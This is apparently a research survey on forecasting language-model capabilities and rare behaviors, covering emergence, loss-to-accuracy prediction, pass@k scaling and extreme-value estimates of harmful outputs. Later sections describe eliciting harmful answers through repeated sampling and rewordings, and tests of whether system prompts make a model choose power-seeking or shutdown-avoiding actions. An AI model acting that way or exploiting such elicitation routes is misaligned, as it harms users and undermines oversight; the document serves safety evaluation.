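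Averaging over unequal questions could produce the same bend. Suppose one question starts with a loss of 6, which each tenfold increase in model size divides by 1.2, and another starts with a loss of 16, which each increase halves. Both follow the formula exactly, but the negative logarithm of their average pass rate goes from 6.69 to 5.64, 4.08 and 2.49, falling by 16%, then 28%, then 39%. The question with the higher pass rate dominates the average, much as the best circuit does in the theorem. Hu and colleagues fitted only the averages on these eight tasks because they expected the questions within each task to be similar. Fitting the 20 questions in each task separately would help show whether the acceleration comes from the model or from the averaging.

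### The dispute in 2026

Recent work mostly treats the metric as a partial explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some cases of emergence but not all. Sharp transitions also occur in continuous measures and in the losses on single examples.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that performance on its tests switched abruptly back and forth during training, while scores on ten common datasets stayed stable. The switching also appeared in the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the incorrect one, a measure that involves no threshold. The metric is therefore unlikely to have caused the switching, but this pattern also differs from an ability that larger models acquire and keep.

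*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point, which suggests a real reorganization inside the models. But the models were small, and such measures don't show whether a model can do a particular task.

Some researchers doubt that the abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the view that these abilities result from in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. If so, an apparent jump in many separate abilities could be an improvement in one general skill.

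*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a fairly standard set of checks before claiming that an ability is emergent: using a continuous score where possible, separating items by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing worked examples, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the jump. Separating the items probably takes the least work, because it needs no new runs if the evaluator has kept the results for each item. For multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the right option, compared with guessing, is a safer continuous score than the loss, which can improve through calibration alone.

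How steep a curve looks always depends partly on the scale. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has units that represent equal gains in ability. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter, whereas any success could be valuable in scientific research. The essay also applies the exact-match argument to long tasks, where the chance of success is roughly the success rate per step raised to the number of steps. On a 50-step task, raising the rate per step from 90% to 99% increases the chance of finishing from 0.5% to 61%.

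Predictability depends less on the scale, because a forecast of an exact-match score is either close to the eventual result or not. Predictability is therefore the more useful of the two properties to argue about, and researchers have made some progress on forecasting since 2022. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a method that fine-tunes small models so that an ability appears earlier, then uses the shift to estimate when it will appear without fine-tuning.

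## Predicting average accuracy from average loss

Developers can forecast a large model's average loss fairly well from the losses of smaller models, but they usually care more about its accuracy, the share of questions it will answer correctly. Converting a loss forecast into an accuracy forecast is hard because two models with the same average loss can have different accuracies.

A forecast can go wrong at either of two steps. The first predicts *answer loss* (the average loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's items) from training loss, and the second predicts accuracy from answer loss.

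### From training loss to answer loss

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied the first step with 528 models trained on six collections of text, one of them entirely code. Within each collection, answer loss followed a smooth curve:

answer loss ≈ K × (training loss − E)^κ + E′

Here E is the lowest training loss possible on that text, E′ is the answer loss that would remain at that point, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. The curve was different for each collection, so a model trained on code and a model trained on web pages could have the same training loss but different answer losses. The relation between answer loss and the share of wrong answers was roughly the same for all six collections, which makes answer loss a better starting point than training loss for forecasting accuracy.

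Researchers disagree about whether models trained on the same text have the same accuracy at the same training loss. Du and colleagues found that they do, regardless of size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports much the same, even for models with randomized architectures, as long as the mix of training data is fixed. But *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance study, reports exceptions. On the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones at the same training loss, perhaps because they had trained for longer to reach it. On GSM8K, models with a cosine learning-rate schedule did worse at a given loss than models with a constant rate. Equal training loss probably predicts equal accuracy reasonably well only when the training recipe is also the same.

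### A theorem with the wrong units

Even a perfect forecast of answer loss leaves the second step. If each item has one correct answer, accuracy is the arithmetic mean of the pass rates, but the average loss gives only their geometric mean. Xu and colleagues' theorem adds a correction for this Jensen gap:

accuracy ≈ g + (1 − g) × (exp(−μ) + σ²/(2μ))

Here g is the accuracy of random guessing, and the theorem defines μ and σ² as the mean and variance of the answer losses.

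With those definitions the correction is wrong. The expansion used earlier for the Jensen gap gives exp(−μ) × σ²/2 instead. The proof misapplies a lemma that the arithmetic mean of a list of positive numbers exceeds the geometric mean by about σ²/(2μ), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of *those numbers*. The numbers here are pass rates, but the proof substitutes the mean and variance of the losses.

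The earlier pair of items with losses of 1 and 3 shows how much this matters when g is zero.

| Correction added to exp(−2) | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.135 |
| σ²/(2μ), using losses (as printed) | 0.385 |
| σ²/(2μ), using pass rates | 0.196 |
| exp(−μ) × σ²/2, using losses | 0.203 |
| *True value* | *0.209* |

The printed correction is too large by a factor of exp(μ)/μ, which is at least 2.7 for any mean loss μ. Choosing items with more similar losses doesn't reduce this factor, because the printed and correct corrections both shrink in proportion to the variance.

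The mistake doesn't affect the forecasts. Xu and colleagues leave the correction out and fit

accuracy = g + (1 − g) × exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

to groups of items that are similar enough for the gap to be small, where C is compute and a, b, c and g are fitted constants. It does affect their stated test of similarity, which is that σ²/μ² should be far below one in loss units. Two items with losses of 4.5 and 7.5 easily meet this condition, with a ratio of 0.06, but their mean pass rate is 2.4 times exp(−6). Fortunately, the method itself groups items by their pass rates, and in those units the lemma is correct.

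### Grouping items by difficulty

Xu and colleagues trained eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of a ninth with 70 billion. The ninth took about 27 times as much compute as the largest of the eight. Each small model, along with the versions saved just before and after it in training, attempted every item 100 times to smooth out noise. Each item's pass rates, ordered by model size, show how its difficulty changes with scale.

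Xu and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to put items with similar lists into groups of at least ten, and limited how far an item could be from its group's center. They fitted the formula to each group and discarded groups whose curves barely rose or leveled off too low. They averaged the forecasts for the remaining groups, then converted the result into a score for the whole benchmark. The conversion used a curve fitted to the small models and to Qwen2-72B, an existing model about the same size as the target.

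The table gives the errors in percentage points over eight benchmarks.

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping by difficulty | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| Grouping by difficulty, without Qwen2-72B | 2.65 | 4.98 |
| One curve from compute to accuracy | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| One curve from compute to pass rate | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Training loss first, then accuracy | 5.29 | 9.39 |

Much of the improvement comes from Qwen2-72B. Its scores differ from the new model's by only 2.62 points on average, so predicting that the new model would match Qwen2-72B's scores would have been about as accurate as grouping without Qwen2-72B. Grouping still helps, because including Qwen2-72B brings its error down to 1.55 points, clearly better than 2.62. Adding the same data point to the single accuracy curve barely helped (3.08). But a developer building a model larger than any existing one has no such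 reference model.

The 1.55 may also somewhat understate the method's error, because Xu and colleagues compared clustering algorithms by their errors on the same 70-billion-parameter model. The standard version of their algorithm had an average error of 2.51. They also reused the groups to forecast a model with a different architecture, which is a better test of how well the method generalizes. The average error on that model was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11, compared with 3.95 and 7.86 for the single accuracy curve.

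The discarded groups can make up a large part of a benchmark. The method kept 94% of the items in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 53% of those in BBH, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. It also excludes every item that no small model solved, because small models' results on such an item don't indicate when larger models will start to solve it.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* addresses this last problem by showing the model part of a worked solution, or by mixing its predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. More help raises accuracy much as more compute does, so a single S-shaped curve can describe both. The forecast is the curve's value with no help. With hints from the stronger model, a curve fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute predicted the target's 25.9% accuracy on GSM8K to within 3 points. A standard fit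 to the same models was 13 points too low.

Researchers still disagree about whether forecasts need these intermediate steps. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits accuracy directly to the training budget with two constants, without using the loss. It reports good forecasts at up to 6.7 times the budget of the models used for fitting. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), an analysis of existing data, found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases and showed that seemingly harmless changes to the setup could completely alter the trend. The two results are compatible, since the first paper holds the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. Forecasting is much easier for a developer who varies only model size than for someone who pools results from different laboratories.

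### The probability of wrong answers

Xu and colleagues exclude multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the options, because a model's probability for the right option doesn't determine whether it picks that option. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much this reduces predictability. Using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated how strongly the score on each question correlated with training compute.

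On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Converting the log-probability to a probability left the rank correlations unchanged, because it preserves the order of the models. Dividing this probability by the total probability of the listed options lowered the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

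The large drop comes at the step that brings in the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model answers correctly if the other three options have 0.2 each and incorrectly if one of them has 0.6, but the loss is the same in both cases. Larger models tended to give more probability to both the right option and the wrong ones, plausibly because they get better at recognizing what an answer should look like. For a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

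Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem. In an invented example, two questions each have a right option with a probability of 0.4 and wrong options B and C with 0.3 each, so the model answers both correctly. In a larger model, B rises to 0.5 and C falls to 0.1 on the first question, while C rises to 0.5 and B falls to 0.1 on the second. The average probability of each option is unchanged, but accuracy falls from 100% to zero. Grouping the questions by loss can't help either, because all the losses are equal.

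Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately on each question, though they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately. The way they measure predictability also causes some of the final drop, from the Brier score to accuracy. Accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1, so even if every model above a certain size gets it right and every smaller one gets it wrong, the rank correlation can't exceed about 0.87, and it is below 0.75 if the change happens among the smallest or largest quarter of the models. This limit doesn't explain the earlier drop from 90% to 40%, because both of those scores are continuous.

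### Using token probabilities instead of their average

An average discards the spread of the losses, so a forecaster could use every loss instead. Hu, Pan and colleagues (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026) trained a small neural network called NeuNeu to do this. It uses the first fifth of a model's training run to predict accuracy over the rest. Its inputs are the accuracies so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of web text. The researchers trained it on 144 public training runs and tested it on new runs, including some from other model families.

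NeuNeu predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve from average loss to accuracy, had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss instead of a forecast.

They also trained one version of the network with no token probabilities as input and another with only average probabilities. The headline figures count each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate task, so the table also shows averages that count MMLU as one of ten benchmarks. Apart from the two headline errors, the figures are calculated from the errors listed for each benchmark.

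| Forecast based on | Error, 66 tasks | Error, 10 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, true average loss | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Network, past accuracies only | 2.11 | 2.12 |
| Network, plus average probabilities | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Network, plus all token probabilities | 1.99 | 1.81 |

Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve to using a flexible network that takes past accuracies as input, and about 10% to the token probabilities. If MMLU is counted as one benchmark, the token probabilities account for about 18%. Average probabilities did not improve the forecasts under either calculation, and they made them clearly worse when MMLU was counted as one benchmark.

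That comparison is a little unfair to averages. The version with average probabilities blends the values from all past checkpoints into one, so it can't recover the latest average, while the full version receives the latest token probabilities. A fairer test would give the network the latest average alone. NeuNeu's 1.99 also isn't comparable with Xu and colleagues' 1.55, because it is easier to forecast the rest of a run that has already begun than to forecast a model nobody has started training.

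*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* gives more evidence that the way of summarizing tokens matters. Across 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks, average loss on web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy. Using more relevant text didn't help, as a weighted average loss on expert solutions to the problems reached only 0.33. A learned combination of 80 statistics from such solutions reached 0.81 on benchmarks it had not been fitted to. The most useful single statistic was how often the model's top choice matched the expert's token, with extra weight on rare tokens, which is closer to a share of items than to an average of logarithms.

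### Smooth averages over unlike items

Average performance over many tasks is often easier to predict than performance on a single task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted curves from training loss to the share of wrong answers on seven benchmarks. The curves fit the average fairly well but were systematically wrong for some benchmarks, including HellaSwag and ARC Challenge. Their curve has no upper limit, so it overestimates the error rates of weak models, which can't do much worse than guessing.

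Wu and Lo's grouping by difficulty showed that a flat average can hide opposite trends. A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes, and Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found a clear case of this in how models learn English grammar. They followed ten training runs of each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They tested whether the models preferred the correct verb in sentences such as "The athlete near the bikes is", where the noun just before the verb can be misleading.

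Average accuracy changed little at first and then rose, gradually in the smaller models. The models initially preferred "is" to "are" nearly always, probably because "is" is more common. They then began to match the verb to the nearest noun, so accuracy rose sharply on some types of sentence and fell sharply on others. They improved on all types only later. An idealized version of these stages shows how much can be lost in the average.

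| Subject and nearest noun | Always "is" | Match nearest noun | Match subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Singular, plural | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Plural, plural | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Plural, singular | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Between the first two stages, half of the sentence types reverse completely and the average doesn't move.

The changes may look sharp partly because of the scoring, since similar sentences would cross accuracy's threshold at about the same time even if their log-odds shifted gradually. Michaelov and Arnett had the log-probabilities, so plotting the average log-odds for each type would show how gradual the shift was. The scoring less easily explains the reversals, because a model that starts giving the wrong verb a higher probability than the right one has got worse on any scale. The study is exploratory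 and covers one grammatical rule in small models, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are on other benchmarks.

Forecasting by groups only partly protects against this. Xu and colleagues' method discards any group whose accuracy doesn't rise with model size and estimates that group's effect on the total from the items that improve. The forecast for the whole benchmark could still be accurate, but a developer who wants to know which abilities a larger model might lose would have to look at the discarded groups.

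## Repeated attempts and rare behaviors

People often give a model more than one chance. A programmer can ask for fifty versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests, and someone looking for harmful instructions can repeat a request until the model complies. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

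pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a set of items, pass@k is the arithmetic mean of these values. It is the share of items the model should solve with k attempts at each.

### When the mean probability is enough

Suppose half the items have a success probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.001. The mean is about 0.25, and putting it into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a pass@10 of 94%. The true figure is 50%, because ten attempts solve almost all of the first half and only 1% of the second. The formula is concave in p for k > 1, so by Jensen's inequality, using the mean overestimates pass@k whenever the items' probabilities differ.

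When every attempt must succeed, using the mean probability underestimates the chance of success instead. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, which is convex in p. For these items, the average chance that all ten attempts succeed is 0.05%, but calculating it from the mean probability gives about 0.0001%.

If the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, both quantities have simple formulas, which *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) sets out. For example, the average chance that all k attempts fail is

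β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the mean is again 0.25, but pass@10 is 66% and all ten attempts succeed 1.6% of the time. Three sets of items with the same mean can therefore have a pass@10 of 50%, 66% or 94%.

If each attempt uses a new item drawn at random, the mean per-item probability is enough to calculate the chance of seeing a behavior at least once. Suppose the mean is 25% and ten users each send one randomly drawn item and get one output. Each output has a 25% chance of showing the behavior, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. For n items and a mean of m, the chance is 1 − (1 − m)^n, however much the probabilities vary between items.

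Even on a single item, plugging an estimate into the formula for pass@k causes an error. If p is 0.1, the true pass@10 is 65%. An evaluator who makes ten attempts and puts the observed success rate into the formula will get only 49% on average. The usual remedy is to make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of those attempts includes a success:

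1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This estimate is right on average, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives its variance. But the estimate requires n to be at least k, so an evaluator who wants a result for k = 10,000 has to make at least 10,000 attempts or extrapolate.

### A power law from unequal items

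Brown and colleagues found a regular pattern to extrapolate in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On mathematics problems, the negative log of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern for attempts to get around the safeguards of several commercial models.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that the power law is puzzling, because −ln(pass@k) on a single item is close to (1 − p)^k when k is large and so should fall exponentially. If p is 0.1, going from 50 attempts to 100 cuts the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.003%. Under a power law with b = 0.37, the same doubling lowers −ln(pass@k) by only 23%.

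The explanation is that items differ, and some have probabilities very close to zero. After k attempts, most of the unsolved items are those with a probability below roughly 1/k. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many such items there are. Suppose that near zero the density of the per-item probabilities is approximately C × p^(b−1), for positive constants C and b. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and averaging this over the items gives

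average failure rate ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Since −ln(1 − x) is close to x when x is small, −ln(pass@k) follows the same power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law with exponent b implies a density of this form.

Even a uniform distribution of probabilities between 0 and 1 produces a power law for large k. The average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), so b is close to 1. An exponent below 1 means that items are increasingly concentrated toward zero probability.

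Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation using Brown and colleagues' data, in which Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. On each problem, −ln(pass@k) fell exponentially, while the figure for the whole set followed a power law. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. According to the fitted curves, the largest model's success rate rises from 1.6% with one attempt to 47% with 100 and 87% with 10,000. The smallest model's rises from 0.03% to 4% and 26% at the same numbers of attempts.

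Llama 3 8B is an exception that supports this explanation. When Hughes and colleagues tried to get harmful replies from it, the failure rate fell faster than any power law as the number of attempts grew. All 159 prompts had worked within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of prompts with near-zero success probabilities to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

A power law can't continue forever on a fixed test, though. Once k is well above 1/p for the hardest of the 128 problems, the average failure rate falls exponentially too. If the model can never solve some problems, the curve levels off instead. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that the pattern comes partly from how people choose benchmarks, since designers look for a range of difficulty and researchers prefer to write about striking regularities.

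### Forecasting pass@k from fewer attempts

The usual way to estimate the exponent is to calculate pass@k at several values of k and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the per-item success rates and calculate the exponent from it. They can't measure a probability below about one over the number of attempts, but they can count the items with no successes, so they choose a distribution that puts about that share of items in the lowest range. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their method's relative error was about a tenth of the line-fitting method's.

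*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that both methods predict poorly from small samples. The straight line often predicted success rates above 100%. It also has a more basic problem, because the values of pass@k at different k all come from the same attempts and so aren't independent data points. The fitted distribution predicted better but consistently underestimated pass@k for large k.

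Kazdan and colleagues' replacement fits a beta distribution directly to the success counts and gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because the hard problems determine pass@k when k is large. On mathematics, coding and jailbreaking data, its estimates came closest to the rates measured with 10,000 attempts per problem. They couldn't isolate how much choosing problems this way contributed on the real data. On synthetic data, it helped most when a few hard problems were mixed with many easy ones.

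A beta distribution may not match the true distribution of per-item probabilities, and then even unlimited data won't remove the error. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, a single beta distribution scored better than a mixture of several on a standard statistical criterion in 95% of fits to repeated tasks. This is some evidence that a single beta distribution is adequate, but with few trials per item, the simpler model would often score better even if it were wrong.

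### Averaging the logs instead

The power law describes the log of the mean success rate. A short calculation shows that the exponent stays the same if we use the mean of the logs instead.

Write x for e^(−kp), the approximate chance that k attempts at an item all fail. The negative log of the item's pass@k is then

−ln(1 − x) = x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …

The first term averages to C × Γ(b) × k^(−b), as before. In the second term, x² is e^(−2kp), which is the failure rate after twice as many attempts, so its average has 2k in place of k. The same applies to the later terms, and adding them all up gives

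mean of −ln(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b) × (1 + 1/2^(b+1) + 1/3^(b+1) + …)

The sum in brackets is ζ(b + 1), where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. It is about 2.6 when b is 0.5, and 3.3 when b is 0.37. On logarithmic axes, the two averages therefore give parallel lines for large k. When b is 0.5, items with an arithmetic mean of 99% have a geometric mean of about 97.4%.

The two averages differ much more if the model can never solve some item. One such item makes the mean of −ln(pass@k) infinite for every k, and in practice an item with no successes in the sample makes the estimate infinite too. The log of the mean levels off as k grows. If 5% of the items are impossible, for example, the mean pass@k approaches 95%.

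The median behaves differently from both. More attempts never change the order of the items, so the median pass@k always belongs to the same item, and that item's failure rate falls exponentially. If the median item has a 0.01 probability of success per attempt, its failure rate after 1,000 attempts is 0.004%, even if the average failure rate is still several percent.

### Spending a fixed number of attempts

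Pass@k assumes that every item gets k attempts, but someone with a fixed budget can choose how to distribute them. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to distribute attempts when a program can check each answer. One is to keep trying a problem until the model solves it, then move on. The other is to cycle through the problems, making one attempt at each and dropping those the model has solved.

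In the earlier example, a problem with a success probability of 0.5 takes two attempts on average, and one with a probability of 0.001 takes 1,000. Solving each problem before starting the next takes an average of 501 attempts per solved problem, which is the mean of 1/p. Switching to a new problem after every attempt takes only about four attempts per solved problem, as long as new problems remain. This is one over the mean of p, because each attempt succeeds with the mean probability of 0.25.

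If b is below 1, which Meir and colleagues describe as the common case, the mean of 1/p is infinite. Retrying each problem until it is solved then makes the number solved grow only as the budget to the power b, so with b = 0.5 it takes four times the budget to solve twice as many. Switching to another problem after each attempt restores growth in proportion to the budget, and Meir and colleagues prove that this is the best switching interval, whatever the distribution of difficulty. This holds for a very large pool of problems. In a small pool, eventually only the hard problems are left.

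### Three measures of rare behavior

Deployed models answer far more queries than any evaluation can contain. Suppose one query in 100,000 elicits a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do. A test with 1,000 queries will miss the problem 99% of the time, but a million user queries have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The mean probability of a harmful answer, five in a million, would be enough to predict this, but the evaluator can't estimate it because it depends entirely on queries that the test is unlikely to include.

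Jones and colleagues try to forecast such cases from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows the behavior. This gives information even when no harmful output appears in the test, because a query with a probability of 0.001 is more worrying than one with a probability of 10⁻⁹. They use three measures of the risk from n queries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries.
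- *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that the behavior occurs at least once if the model answers each query once.

If n queries have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of producing the behavior, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ). The right average for a known list of queries is therefore the geometric mean of the probabilities that the behavior does *not* occur. For queries yet to be drawn, the arithmetic mean is enough, as with the ten users above.

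The three measures can give very different results. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is one in a million and no query exceeds any useful threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. A developer who tested only for queries that reliably cause harm would miss this risk.

### Extrapolating from the largest probabilities

Jones and colleagues make their forecast using *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the log of the share of queries above a given score is approximately linear in that score when the score is high enough. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to estimate the score that only one query in n exceeds.

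On the original scale, the line means that −ln p at that level shrinks as a power of n. Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The value of −ln p has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above 1.7%.

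The main tests concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 substances. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the results on larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests in the evaluation set (the *log-normal baseline*). The table shows the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

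| Measure of risk | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Any occurrence, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the extreme ones. Its estimates of the share of queries above a threshold are especially bad, because a moderate error in the level of the top queries becomes a huge error in how many exceed the threshold. The baseline also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

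An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to decide where to test further, but it is too uncertain to show that a model is safe.

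Jones and colleagues also tested whether certain system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose misaligned actions, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, on multiple-choice questions. Their method's average error for the worst prompt was 0.05 in probability, against 0.12 for the baseline. But when they summarized each prompt's results over ten questions, using the arithmetic mean, geometric mean or minimum, the two methods had similar errors, perhaps because a single extreme answer no longer decided the outcome.

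### Limits of the fit

With only ten data points, the line can change noticeably from one evaluation set to another. In a set of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores cover only the range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast for 90,000 queries extends the line past that range by about twice the range's length, and a forecast for a billion queries extends it by six times the length. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation size, because checking longer ones would have cost too much.

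For most of the misuse results, Jones and colleagues also used a shortcut that takes a single run of the model. They measured the probability of one particular harmful text, or of a keyword within it, rather than the chance of any harmful answer. A model can express the same information in many ways, so this can badly underestimate the risk. They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 outputs per query. The largest probabilities often followed a straight line there too, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 0.5.

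Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a way to measure the chance of any harmful answer with fewer samples. They use a steering vector to make a version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample from it, and correct for the change. If a harmful output is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, it counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. This technique, *importance sampling*, can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using more precise estimates of elicitation probabilities in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

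### More samples and different wordings

Angell and colleagues also show how much the number of attempts matters. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safeguards, to five small open-weight models. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when the software always took the most probable token, and the share that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

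| Model | One answer, most probable tokens | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The safety ranking of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B changed after about 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model's risk is concentrated in fewer requests. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on a tenth of requests and never on the others, while model B gives one 0.01% of the time on every request. With one sample per request, A's rate is ten times B's (0.1% against 0.01%). With 10,000 samples per request, A gives at least one harmful answer on 10% of requests and B on 63%.

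Rewording a request can matter even more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, meant to keep its meaning. For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Even if the other 24 rewordings never produced a harmful answer, the average over all 25 would be 0.76%, about 8,000 times the figure for the original. An evaluator who tests one wording many times can therefore get a precise estimate that poorly predicts what users will see.

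They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst probability among the rest, with good results. This test is easier than it sounds because they split the rewordings at random, so most of the requests in the remaining 70% would also have appeared in the first 30% with different wording.

### Test prompts and real use

All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as later queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real users may find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt to its defenses. If harmful requests are ten times as common in real use as in the test, the true aggregate risk can far exceed the forecast, even if the line fits perfectly.

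In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the dependence on the prompts explicit. They generate prompts from random numbers by a fixed procedure, keep those that produce the most extreme behavior, make variations on them, and repeat. They can then estimate a small probability by multiplying larger ones. For example, if a tenth of the prompts pass each of four successive thresholds, the estimate is one in 10,000. With as few as 200 runs, they could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers.

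The estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were constructed. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using them to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against treating them as rates in real use.

OpenAI has tried to make the test prompts more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a new model continues past user conversations before its release. For GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether the rate of a behavior would rise or fall in 92% of the categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. AlgeriaTech News reports that the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and occasionally by a factor of about 10.

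These errors are much smaller than those of the extreme-value forecasts, but the task is also easier because the behaviors are common enough to count. According to AlgeriaTech News, the method can't reliably detect anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A behavior just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. Extrapolating from the elicitation probabilities of real conversations might make it possible to estimate the rates of rarer behaviors, though it would still miss requests that users think of only after the release.
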